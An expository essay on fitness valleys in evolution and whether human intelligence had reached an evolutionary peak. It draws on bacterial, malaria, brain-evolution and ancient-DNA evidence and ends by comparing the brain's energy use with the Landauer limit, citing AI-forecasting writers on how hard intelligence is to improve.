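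Joshua Nahum and colleagues (2015) tested whether dividing a population of bacteria helps it reach higher fitness. They grew *E. coli* in many small wells and let cells move either only between neighbouring wells or between any wells. With restricted movement, fitness rose more slowly at first but ended up higher. On a landscape with one peak, the slower populations would have caught up with the others but not overtaken them. The result agrees with the part of Wright's theory in which partly isolated groups search more widely. It doesn't require any group to have gone downhill, because different groups may have climbed different peaks.

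### Malaria, COVID-19 and cancer

Chloroquine was the standard treatment for malaria until resistant parasites spread. Resistance depends on a transporter protein that removes the drug from the part of the parasite where it acts. Robert Summers and colleagues (2014) tested more than 100 versions of this protein in frog eggs. The protein needed at least two mutations to transport any chloroquine, and four could give full activity. Transport fell if the mutations came in the wrong order.

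Michael Behe, who argues for intelligent design, claimed that chloroquine resistance needs two mutations that are useless or harmful separately. He combined this with an estimate that resistance arises about once in 10²⁰ parasites, and concluded that evolution can't produce most adaptations that require several such mutations. Summers's results support the first part of his claim but not his conclusion, because the two mutations need not arise together.

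Tunnelling theory can be used to estimate how often double mutants should arise. Suppose a badly infected patient carries 10¹² parasites, each of two specific mutations occurs once in a billion births, and a parasite with only one of them has a 1% disadvantage. Each cycle of reproduction then produces about 1,000 new single mutants, which together with their descendants will eventually total about 100,000 parasites. One of these gains the second mutation in about one cycle out of 10,000. With hundreds of millions of malaria cases a year, double mutants should arise often. If resistance is really as rare as one in 10²⁰, the rare steps are probably later ones, such as gaining further mutations and getting into a mosquito before the infection ends.

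It is uncertain whether this was a valley. The experiments measured transport in frog eggs, not fitness in patients, and a mutation that doesn't improve transport could be neutral. The complete set of mutations does reduce fitness when the drug is absent. After Malawi stopped using chloroquine in 1993, the resistant form of the gene fell from about 85% of infections to 13% by 2000. But we can infer little from this about the fitness of parasites with only some of the mutations when the drug is present.

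There is better evidence of a valley for Omicron, the COVID-19 variant that may have evolved under relaxed selection during one long infection. Alief Moulana and colleagues (2022) tested nearly all combinations of 15 Omicron mutations in the part of the virus that attaches to human cells (the spike protein data in the table above). Several of these mutations help the virus escape antibodies but weaken its attachment, and other mutations restore it. A virus with only the escape mutations could therefore have been at a disadvantage in most people.

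It is harder to establish where the virus made the crossing. *Evolutionary Mechanisms of the Emergence of the Variants of Concern of SARS-CoV-2*, a review, describes simulations that support an origin in patients with weak immune systems, but adds that under some conditions the virus could also cross a valley while passing directly between ordinary patients. Other researchers have proposed that Omicron evolved in animals, or in a human population with little testing. Nobody has found the patient in whom it began. Different people's antibodies attack different parts of the virus, which ought to slow it down, but Draghi and colleagues suggest that this variety may also relax selection on each part and make valleys easier to cross.

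Tumours also provide evidence on valley crossing. Some produce bursts of mutations through APOBECs, enzymes that alter DNA. According to *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers*, these bursts should help cells cross valleys, because a lineage carrying one mutation is more likely to gain the next before it dies out. In genome data from a large collection of tumours, those with signs of APOBEC activity showed patterns consistent with more crossings. This is weaker evidence than a measured fitness landscape, because researchers infer the fitness of the intermediates instead of testing it.

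### Traces of valleys in animals

Better evidence from animals comes from transfer RNA, a molecule that folds into shape because letters in one part of its strand pair with letters in another, A with U and G with C. Switching from one matching pair to the other takes two mutations, with a mismatch after the first. Margarita Meer and colleagues (2010) compared these pairs in the mitochondria of 83 mammal species. Such switches had happened repeatedly, but 30 to 40 times more slowly than pairs of neutral changes. From these rates and the rarity of mismatches among living people, they estimated that a typical mismatch lowers fitness by 0.1% to 1%. They concluded that the mismatches had stayed rare during the switches, as in stochastic tunnelling.

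So mammals do cross valleys two mutations wide and about as deep as the one in Alexander's example. This case is easier than most because mitochondrial DNA mutates much faster than the rest of an animal's genome and passes from mother to offspring with almost no mixing, so recombination doesn't break up a successful pair. The new pair works about as well as the old one, so the switches show that mammals can cross a valley, but not that they often gain by it.

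Proteins provide less direct evidence of the same kind. In 2002 Alexey Kondrashov and colleagues compared human proteins with their counterparts in other species. In about one difference in ten, the amino acid that is normal in the other species causes disease when it occurs in a human. Something else in the other species' protein must compensate for it. But the compensating change may have come first, while it was neutral, in which case no ancestor was worse off. Comparing present-day proteins can't show which mutation came first.

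Rogers's best natural example is *Partula suturalis*, a snail from the Pacific island of Moorea whose shell coiled to the right in the east of its range and to the left in the west. Snails that coil in opposite directions often can't mate with each other, so snails with the rarer coil leave few offspring. In the east, however, *P. suturalis* lived alongside a left-handed relative, and coiling the other way prevented useless matings between the two species. A snail's coil also depends on its mother's genes and not its own, so the first snail with the new gene still had a normal shell and could find a mate. Both facts make the valley shallower, and Rogers admits that they may have removed it altogether.

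A bad design that has lasted is evidence that evolution sometimes fails to cross a valley. In the vertebrate eye, nerves and blood vessels run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole that creates a blind spot. In octopuses and squid, the nerves run behind the retina. Reversing the vertebrate retina in small steps would presumably produce many bad eyes along the way, so vertebrates are a natural example of a lineage stuck on a lower peak.

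How much lower is open to dispute. The vertebrate arrangement puts the light-sensitive cells next to a layer that nourishes them and recycles their worn-out parts. Kristian Franze and colleagues (2007) found that long cells in the retina act like optical fibres and carry light through the tissue in front, so less light is lost. Eagles see extremely well with the same layout. The blind spot is a real but small defect, since each eye covers the other's. The octopus layout may be no better overall, or selection may have improved a poor vertebrate layout with later additions until replacing it would gain little.

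A similar doubt applies to the nerve that takes a 20-foot detour through a giraffe's neck. It supplies branches to the windpipe and gullet, so part of the route has a use, although this hardly justifies the whole length. A direct route is possible. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the nerve on the right side goes straight to the voice box because the artery it normally loops around developed differently. These people usually speak normally, but the unusual artery can press on the gullet. The direct route comes with this change to the blood vessels, which may keep selection from favouring it. Or the detour may do a giraffe so little harm that selection hardly acts on it. The nerve is good evidence that evolution doesn't redesign bodies from scratch, but we can't infer much from it about how deep the valley is.

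### From single proteins to brains

Nearly all the measured crossings come from organisms with very large populations. Papkou and colleagues put the effective population size of *E. coli* at more than 100 million, while the common estimate for our ancestors is about 10,000. At the same mutation rate and valley depth, tunnelling would take our ancestors at least 10,000 times as many generations, and their generations were far longer.

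The landscapes are also tiny, with the largest covering nine of the millions of DNA letters in a bacterial genome. Researchers usually pick sites that lie close together in one protein, where mutations interact most strongly, so these studies may exaggerate how common valleys are. Li and Zhang acknowledge that real landscapes have far more sites, and cite work suggesting that the main difficulty there is finding a fitter genotype among many equally fit ones. Neutral drift would then matter more than valley crossing, but drift is slow too.

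Many traits of animals and plants depend on thousands of genes, each with a small effect. A population can change such a trait without waiting for a particular mutation, because it already contains many variants that raise or lower the trait, and selection makes some of them more common. Breeders at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for high oil content in 1896. Over about 100 generations they raised it from roughly 5% to 20%, far outside the original range, and the plants kept responding to selection. Fitness valleys seem to be little obstacle to evolution when it only has to increase or decrease an existing trait.

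Brain size responds in the same way. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and after two generations the two groups' brains differed by 9% relative to body size. Females from the large-brained lines did better on a simple test with numbers. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young, so in the wild the benefits of a larger brain might not have outweighed these disadvantages. The experiment changed only the size of an existing organ, and a brain that learns differently might require many changes that are useless separately. No experiment has yet tested such a redesign in any animal.

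## Whether human intelligence had reached an evolutionary peak

When people began to farm, their brains could have been in one of three situations. A fitness valley might have cut them off from a better design. Greater intelligence might have been within reach, but not worth the extra food, more dangerous births and longer childhoods it required. Or selection might still have been raising intelligence when cultural change, which is much faster than genetic change, overtook it. Step 3 of the inference about intelligence requires the first situation. The situation may also differ for the brain's size, its wiring and the way it learns, since these need not have evolved together.

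### Brain size in the fossil record

About five million years ago, our ancestors probably had brains of around 350 millilitres, slightly smaller than a chimpanzee's. The average human brain today is about 1,350 millilitres, roughly four times as large.

| Species | Approximate date | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.4 million years ago | 300–350 ml |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.2 million years ago | 450 ml |
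| Early *Homo erectus* | 1.8 million years ago | 850 ml |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 500,000 years ago | 1,200 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to now | 1,350–1,450 ml |

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but brain volumes are consistent with it. Brains grew by about 90% in the 1.4 million years before early *Homo erectus* and by about 60% in the 1.5 million years after. Growth slowed, but far less than one would expect if each improvement were far harder to find than the last.

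The growth in brain size also looks gradual. Thomas Püschel and colleagues (2024) analysed seven million years of fossils and found that most of the increase happened within species, not in jumps between them. A population that tunnels across a fitness valley changes abruptly, so this pattern looks more like ordinary uphill selection. However, skulls show only brain volume, and a change in wiring would leave little trace.

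Brain size rose extremely slowly on average, since a fourfold increase over 200,000 generations is 0.0007% per generation. By comparison, the guppies that Kotrschal and colleagues bred for large and small brains differed in brain size by 9% after two generations. If adult human brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10%, and most of that variation is inherited, then parents in each generation needed brains only about a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation above average to produce the whole increase. Selection could easily have increased brain size thousands of times faster, so a lack of suitable mutations is unlikely to have held it back. A larger brain was probably not worth having most of the time, and the best size rose slowly as diets, tools and social life changed. In some lineages it did not rise at all. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago,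 had a brain of roughly 500 millilitres.

Brain volume then levelled off. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains as large as ours, though longer and lower. Simon Neubauer and colleagues (2018) found that the rounder modern shape appeared only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the brain kept changing after it stopped getting larger.

Researchers dispute whether brains have since shrunk. Many anthropologists accept a decline of around 10% since the last ice age. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed 985 skulls and dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago, linking it to people relying more on knowledge held by the group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) objected that more than half of those skulls came from roughly the last century, leaving few from the crucial period, and found no decline when they reanalysed the data. DeSilva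 and colleagues replied in 2023 that the shrinkage was real even if its date was uncertain. The answer matters little for intelligence. Bodies also became smaller over the same period, and brain volume and test scores correlate at only 0.2 to 0.3 among living people, so a 10% loss of volume would predict a drop of three to five IQ points.

### A larger primate brain

In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. They dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. Their counts are close to what one would predict by enlarging a monkey's brain to human size.

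The prediction works because primate brains scale in an unusual way. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is far more than ten times as heavy. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only roughly ten times as heavy. Our distant primate ancestors had already evolved this compact layout, and brains in the human line grew larger while keeping it.

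If that is the main explanation, human intelligence evolved along an uphill path within an existing design, without having to cross a fitness valley. It would then be no evidence that populations cross valleys readily, and it would leave open whether the primate design is itself a good one.

Bird brains suggest that the human brain has at least one weakness. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that parrots and crows pack about twice as many neurons into a gram of brain as primates do. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut, yet its forebrain has more neurons than that of a macaque, whose brain is the size of a lemon. Pigeon neurons also use only about a third as much glucose as mammalian ones. Flight presumably favored small, light brains, and mammals either had no evolutionary path to this layout or had no use for it. A primate brain with bird-like neuron density would be a good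 candidate for a better design across a fitness valley. But small neurons may have drawbacks in a large brain, where signals travel further, and no bird has a brain large enough to test this.

Neuron counts also can't fully explain ability. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, nearly all of them in the cerebellum. Long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the cortex as humans do. Some differences in wiring must matter. One known candidate is the bundle of fibres linking the brain's main language areas, which is much more extensive in humans than in chimpanzees.

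### Genes found only in humans

A few of the genetic changes behind the larger cortex are now fairly well understood, and two of the best known began with duplicated genes.

*ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago, when a copying error produced a partial duplicate of an older gene. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues showed in 2015 that it increases the number of cells that produce neurons in the developing cortex. When they put the gene into mouse embryos, some of the normally smooth cortexes began to fold. Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) inserted it into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex. The duplicate acquired this effect only later, when a change to a single DNA letter altered how cells read the gene and gave its protein a new ending.

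The *NOTCH2NL* genes began as a nonworking partial copy of the gene *NOTCH2* in an ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. Three or four million years ago, in the human line only, a stretch of the intact original overwrote the faulty part and repaired it. Further duplication then produced several working copies. Two teams reported in 2018 that these genes delay the point at which the cortex's stem cells turn into neurons, so the stem cells divide more often and eventually produce more neurons. The repair shows that a broken copy can regain its function, whereas the earlier estimate of how quickly a spare gene breaks assumed that it was lost for good.

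Neither history requires a fitness valley. The duplicates seem to have been roughly neutral until one further event made them useful, so there was only a short plateau to cross. But because the copies are similar and close together, chromosomes can more easily misalign and lose or gain a segment. Losing or gaining the segment that contains *NOTCH2NL* can lead to an unusually small or large head, and raises the risk of autism or schizophrenia.

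The closest thing to evidence that human evolution crossed fitness valleys comes from human accelerated regions, short stretches of DNA that hardly changed for many millions of years and then changed quickly in our ancestors. Many of them control genes in the developing brain. Sean Whalen, Katherine Pollard and colleagues (2023) predicted the effect of each human change separately and tested a selection in human and chimpanzee cells. In 43% of the regions, some changes had large effects in opposite directions. Crossing a valley would produce this pattern if a harmful mutation was followed by one that compensated for it. The same pattern would appear without a valley if a beneficial change overshot and a later one improved fitness by partly reversing it.

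Nobody has shown that any step towards human intelligence required crossing a fitness valley. But researchers understand the effects of only a handful of the millions of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and they can't measure how many children an ancestor with half of a given set of these differences would have had.

### What a better brain costs

Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day in any species, so a human brain needs a little over 500. In 2012 she and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo calculated that a primate with a human brain and body would have to eat for more than nine hours a day if it lived on raw food, as apes do. Great apes already feed for most of the time available. On this account, they can support a large body or a large brain but not both, and our ancestors escaped the limit by cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and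 easier to digest. If so, a change in environment would have meant that the energy demands of a larger brain could be met, without evolution having to cross a fitness valley.

Much of the burden of a large brain falls on children. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) found that the brain's demand for energy peaks at around age five, when it takes about two-thirds of the energy a resting child uses. Bodies grow most slowly at about the same age, probably because the brain leaves little energy to spare. Human childhood is long as a result, and delaying reproduction reduces fitness. If 1% of adolescents die each year, a mutation that postpones the first birth by a year loses at least 1% of its potential parents. That is as large as the fitness lost to each part of the unfinished eye, and the loss never goes away. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add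 that a dangerous environment makes intelligence less valuable, because an animal that dies young has less time to use what it has learned.

A larger brain at birth has a drawback, but it is less certain what that drawback is. The traditional view is that a pelvis suited to walking limits the size of a baby's head, and that this is why human babies are born with a smaller share of their adult brain size than chimpanzees. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) argued instead that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply, and that a slightly wider pelvis would hardly affect walking.

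The extra food a larger brain needs and the danger it adds to childbirth could alone explain the long plateau in brain size. If so, the population was at a true peak for reproduction, and small genetic changes could have produced better thinkers who left fewer descendants. With plentiful food and modern obstetrics, small steps could improve on such a brain. These burdens are a less convincing explanation of how well the brain is wired, since a better way of learning would not necessarily use more energy.

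### Why people differ

People differ a great deal in their scores on tests of reasoning, and researchers using twin studies attribute half or more of the variation among adults to genetic differences. If selection had brought the human brain to a peak, one might expect everyone to be near it, and so to differ less.

Part of the reason is that mutation never stops. Each child is born with about 70 new mutations, of which perhaps one or two do some harm. Selection removes harmful mutations slowly, so they build up until they are removed as fast as they arise, which geneticists call mutation–selection balance. If every birth adds one mutation that lowers fitness by 1%, the average person carries about 100 of them. The brain relies on a large share of human genes, so many of these mutations affect it slightly. Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the genes of nearly half a million adults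 and found that people with rare mutations that disable important genes tend to do somewhat worse on cognitive tests. Thousands of common variants also raise or lower cognitive ability very slightly, and selection on most of them is too weak to have removed the less useful version.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2015) uses this balance to answer a common argument that AI will pass through the human range of intelligence very quickly. According to the argument, the least and most able humans have nearly identical brains, so only a small change in design separates them. Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because they have a broken part. Repairing one takes an afternoon, but designing the first fast car takes centuries. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence,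 human ability would vary widely however hard it was to improve the design. She allows an exception if the harm from a typical mutation is closely related to how hard it is to design an improvement, but there is no obvious reason why it should be.

Her argument seems right about design, but human variation is some evidence of how much intelligence could increase within a human body. Suppose 10,000 variants have equal effects on intelligence and the better version of each has a frequency of 50%. A person with the better version of all of them would be about 140 standard deviations above average. This isn't a forecast, because effects that add up within the normal range may not do so far outside it, and some variants that raise test scores surely do harm elsewhere. But the Illinois maize went far beyond its original range in about 100 generations. Even a small fraction of those 140 standard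 deviations would make a person more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and reaching that point wouldn't require crossing a fitness valley.

### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because the first lineage able to start one would do so at once, before evolving any further. The timing of farming fits this only loosely. People had brains of modern size for nearly 300,000 years before they farmed, and then separate groups in about ten regions began farming within several thousand years of each other. These groups are unlikely to have all crossed a genetic threshold together. The climate had just become warmer and steadier, and Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming had been impossible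 during the ice age. But no one has found evidence of farming in the warm period before the ice age, about 125,000 years ago. People may still have lacked some ability then, or just the numbers and accumulated knowledge.

Ancient DNA allows a more direct test of whether selection was still changing the brain. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry et al., 2026) studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. For each of 9.7 million variants, it tested whether knowing when a person lived helps predict the variant's frequency after accounting for the person's ancestry. It found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection. The median selection coefficient was 0.86%, which by the paper's equation would take a variant from 10% of the population to about a third in ten thousand years.

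They also combined many variants into polygenic scores, which add up small genetic effects to predict a trait in people alive today. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years, with a standard error of 0.12. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago. (The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an interview with David Reich, a senior author of the paper, rounds the rise up to a full standard deviation.) Variants associated with brain volume showed no trend, which is some evidence that brains in this region did not shrink for genetic reasons over that time.

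Results like this have been wrong before, as The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains. If two groups differ in a trait because of their environment, a study that mixes them will attribute the difference to whatever variants are more common in one group, and the resulting score will show a genetic gap that doesn't exist. Early claims that selection had changed height in Europe failed largely for this reason. Akbari and colleagues found an enormous trend in height when they left out their correction for ancestry, and none when they applied it. They also repeated the test for years of schooling, which is related to intelligence and has more data. The trend remained when they used effects measured in East Asia, where the same errors of ancestry should not occur. It was in the same direction when they used effects measured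 within families, which avoid the problem altogether, but the evidence was much weaker.

Another challenge comes from Alexander Simon and Graham Coop, who concluded in 2024 that migration and drift account for nearly all the change in European gene frequencies over five thousand years. Akbari and colleagues see no conflict, because they estimate that directional selection explains only about 2% of the change, which is still enough to involve thousands of places in the genome. The palaeoanthropologist Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, considers the results strongly consistent with earlier research.

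It is much less clear which trait selection favoured. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age, and Akbari and colleagues caution that the variants behind the rise overlap heavily with ones that lower the risk of diabetes, so diet may have been the real cause. Scores of this kind explain roughly 5–10% of the differences in test results, so at face value a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts only two to four IQ points. The true genetic change could be larger if the variants that the score misses moved in the same direction, but it could also be smaller.

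The finding is still hard to reconcile with a brain stuck at a fixed peak, because selection appears to have had genetic variants to act on as soon as conditions changed. It doesn't show that the score had been rising steadily until then. At the same pace, the score would have risen by more than 400 standard deviations since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, so the direction must have varied or the pace must usually have been far slower. In Iceland, the genetic score for schooling fell over the past century. A moving peak, with the population following it, would fit both the ancient DNA and the slow growth in brain size seen in fossils.

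### How much selection can do in the time

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor roughly six million years, or 240,000 generations, ago. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a mutation with a 3% advantage, which takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000 animals. He describes this as an average case and would be surprised if it happened ten times faster or slower. If such mutations had to spread one after another, there would have been time for about 300. But mutations can spread at the same time, so the real limit depends on how many selection can favour at once.

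Robert Worden tried to calculate that limit in terms of information in *A speed limit for evolution* (1995). One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. When half of a generation survives, selection supplies about one bit, which is spread across all the organs, including the brain. Worden concluded that selection adds only a fraction of a bit per generation to the brain's design, so human and chimpanzee brains can differ by at most five kilobytes of genetic information, or 40,000 bits. He thought this was too little to specify a language organ from scratch, and that language must therefore rest mostly on abilities other primates already had.

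The physicist David MacKay showed that sex can greatly raise the limit. In his model, each letter of the genome is either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right letters. The population doubles every generation, and the less fit half dies. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation, because the survivors soon become near-copies of each other and further gains depend on new mutations, most of which do harm. With sex, it can gain on the order of the square root of *G* bits per generation, where *G* is the number of letters that matter.

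This works because mating reshuffles the genome. If *G* is 100 million and each letter has an even chance of being right, the number of right letters varies among offspring with a standard deviation of about 5,000. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 4,000 in one generation. Selection does this by slightly changing every letter's frequency at the same time.

As Shulman and Bostrom note, MacKay's model is additive, meaning each letter has the same effect whatever the others are, so it has no epistasis and no valleys. Sex speeds up this kind of climb, but it breaks up the rare combinations needed to cross a deep valley. MacKay also assumes that the fittest half always survives, while in nature many animals die for reasons unrelated to their genes.

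Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit for any kind of selection, with or without sexual reproduction. The information a population gains per generation can't exceed the population's size multiplied by the cost of selection, which is roughly the share of reproduction that selection uses up. For 10,000 people and a cost of 10%, that allows on the order of a thousand bits per generation, far more than Worden's limit. They also found that it takes much less selection to spread information thinly over many genes than to fix single ones. Worden's five kilobytes therefore can't be a strict limit. Evolution probably had ample time to adjust thousands of existing variants, but much less time for a particular series of new mutations to occur.

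### Whether our ancestors were lucky

Shulman and Bostrom explain that human intelligence could have been very hard for evolution to produce, even though evolution did produce it. If intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who asked how hard it was to produce would still live on a planet where it had evolved. This observation selection effect applies equally to fitness valleys. If our ancestors crossed one against odds of a billion to one, we would still find that crossing in our past, so we could infer nothing from it about how easily other populations cross valleys.

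How far to take this depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers. Every observer's ancestors evolved intelligence, so the fact that ours did is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your own existence favours theories on which more observers exist. That supports theories on which intelligence evolves easily so strongly that hardly any evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom admit that such a strong conclusion from almost no data may seem objectionable, and they then examine evidence that still counts under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

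The best evidence on how easily intelligence evolves comes from animals outside our own ancestry, because our existence doesn't guarantee that we would find intelligence in them. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since independently evolved good memories and tool use. In slides on the same subject, Shulman describes three possibilities this leaves open: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step to it from something like a chimpanzee, a crow or an octopus may be very hard, or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second human-level species doesn't settle which is right, since humans occupied the niche first and all their closest relatives died out.

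The date at which intelligence appeared is another clue. The physicist Brandon Carter defined a hard step as one whose average waiting time is longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The three-mutation valley in the worked example just about qualifies, since its average wait is 5.5 billion years for an animal with 25-year generations. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left, intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. With three hard steps, about half of the planets that ever complete them would do so this early. With seven, the share is 21%, and with many more it becomes implausibly small.

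On planets where all the hard steps occur, they also tend to be spread evenly over the time available, however much they differ in difficulty. A few steps spread over 4.5 billion years would be hundreds of millions of years apart, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees'. Ordinary evolution must have produced the other changes in that period. One very lucky event is still possible. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, considers a scenario in which a hard-to-find component of intelligence appeared by chance and selection then tuned the easier parts around it. There is no evidence of such a component, but the dates don't rule it out. The argument from dates also doesn't apply to easier valleys, such as one that takes a few million years to cross.

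In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that environmental conditions determined when evolutionary innovations appeared. Animals, for example, could not have appeared until there was enough oxygen, and appeared reasonably soon afterwards. An innovation that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first success may have prevented later ones by occupying the niche. If they are right, human intelligence evolved roughly when conditions on Earth allowed it, and a coincidence of dates is no reason to think our ancestors were lucky.

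Shulman and Bostrom describe in a footnote one kind of trap that neither model can detect. Some early nervous systems may have been better starting points for intelligence than others, and the first to evolve would have filled the niches in which others might have developed. If nervous systems evolve quickly and easily but good ones are rare, a poor design will evolve early on most planets and persist. On a planet where that design was just good enough to produce human intelligence, the dates would look much as they do on Earth. In that case, all animals with complex brains may have spent half a billion years climbing the same peak or neighbouring ones. The independent evolution of intelligence in crows and octopuses could not reveal this, because both inherited the same kind of neuron that we did.

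## How far the brain is from physical and algorithmic limits

Every animal with a complex brain may have inherited the same mediocre early design, and the history of evolution can't show whether that happened. Physics allows a more direct test of the brain as it is now, because it sets a minimum energy for certain steps in a computation, and physiologists know how much energy the brain uses. Algorithms are harder to judge, because nobody has found a comparable minimum for learning or thinking.

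### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. Before the erasure, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible states fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by warming slightly. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits all the time. A circuit that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 has lost the information about which numbers it added.

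At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which would pay for

20 / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

erasures a second. At body temperature the answer is only 3% lower.

The limit applies only to irreversible steps, which lose information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

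### Six orders of magnitude

The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and an average synapse carries roughly one signal a second. If each signal counts as one bit operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second but uses enough energy for 7 × 10²¹ in theory. It would then be using about 70 million times the minimum energy, or nearly eight orders of magnitude more.

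Yudkowsky's estimate of the gap is smaller. Cannell's essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes him in late 2021 as saying that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the limit. In 2013 Yudkowsky had assumed that synapses fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second and a gap of 700,000, close to his later figure. But *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calculates that an average above 3.1 spikes per second would take more energy than the brain normally uses, so neurons can't average 100. A lower firing rate means fewer operations for the same energy, which makes the brain look less efficient than Yudkowsky claimed.

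What matters much more is the assumption that one signal equals one bit operation. The table compares four ways of counting.

| What counts as one operation | Operations per second | Energy used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron changing state, ten times a second | 10¹² | 7 billion |
| A synaptic signal, once a second | 10¹⁴ | 70 million |
| A synaptic signal, 100 times a second | 10¹⁶ | 700,000 |
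| A step in a detailed simulation of every synapse | 10²¹ | about 7 |

The first count comes from *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025), which assumes that a network could do most of its other work reversibly. The last count comes from *Energetics of the brain and AI*, corrected because the paper's value for the Landauer limit is less than half the standard one. A simulation may take many steps to reproduce details that contribute nothing to thought, so this count probably makes the brain look more efficient than it is.

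Comparing the energy used in a single event with the physical minimum avoids having to guess how many operations the whole brain performs. *Energetics of the brain and AI* puts one synaptic transmission at about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is more than three million times the Landauer minimum for one bit. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) estimates that a synapse needs about 5 million *kT* to learn one bit, or seven million times the minimum. Physicists consulted by the funder Open Philanthropy also expected a large gap. Jared Kaplan thought that the brain almost certainly computes many orders of magnitude less than the Landauer bound would allow for the energy it uses. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points to the nerves that control muscles, which use far more energy than the few bits they carry would require. He suspects that such a large, complicated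 system needs the redundancy.

Living matter can come much closer to the limit. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) found in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* that the machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the Landauer minimum. But cells have been making proteins for billions of years, and assembling a molecule is very different from sending a signal across a brain.

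### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain should be compared with the best irreversible computer that could run on 10 watts, his figure for the brain's power, rather than with the Landauer minimum. He concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of that computer.

The first concerns reliability. The Landauer minimum at room temperature is about 0.018 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Cannell calculates that a switch using 0.02 electronvolts would be wrong 49% of the time, because random heat would flip it almost as easily as the signal. At 0.1 electronvolts it would be wrong about 1% of the time, and dependable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, roughly 55 times the minimum.

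Cannell also argues that a synapse does much more than flip a bit, because it multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, like a weight in an artificial neural network. He assumes a precision of about 8 bits, or 256 distinguishable levels. A synapse represents the result by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. If the average number is *N*, it varies randomly by about √*N*. Telling 256 levels apart requires √*N* to be about 256, so *N* has to be around 65,000, and Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000. That comes to about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, per multiplication, which is a tenth of what a synaptic transmission actually uses. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, the whole brain would need 0.1 to 1 watt for them.

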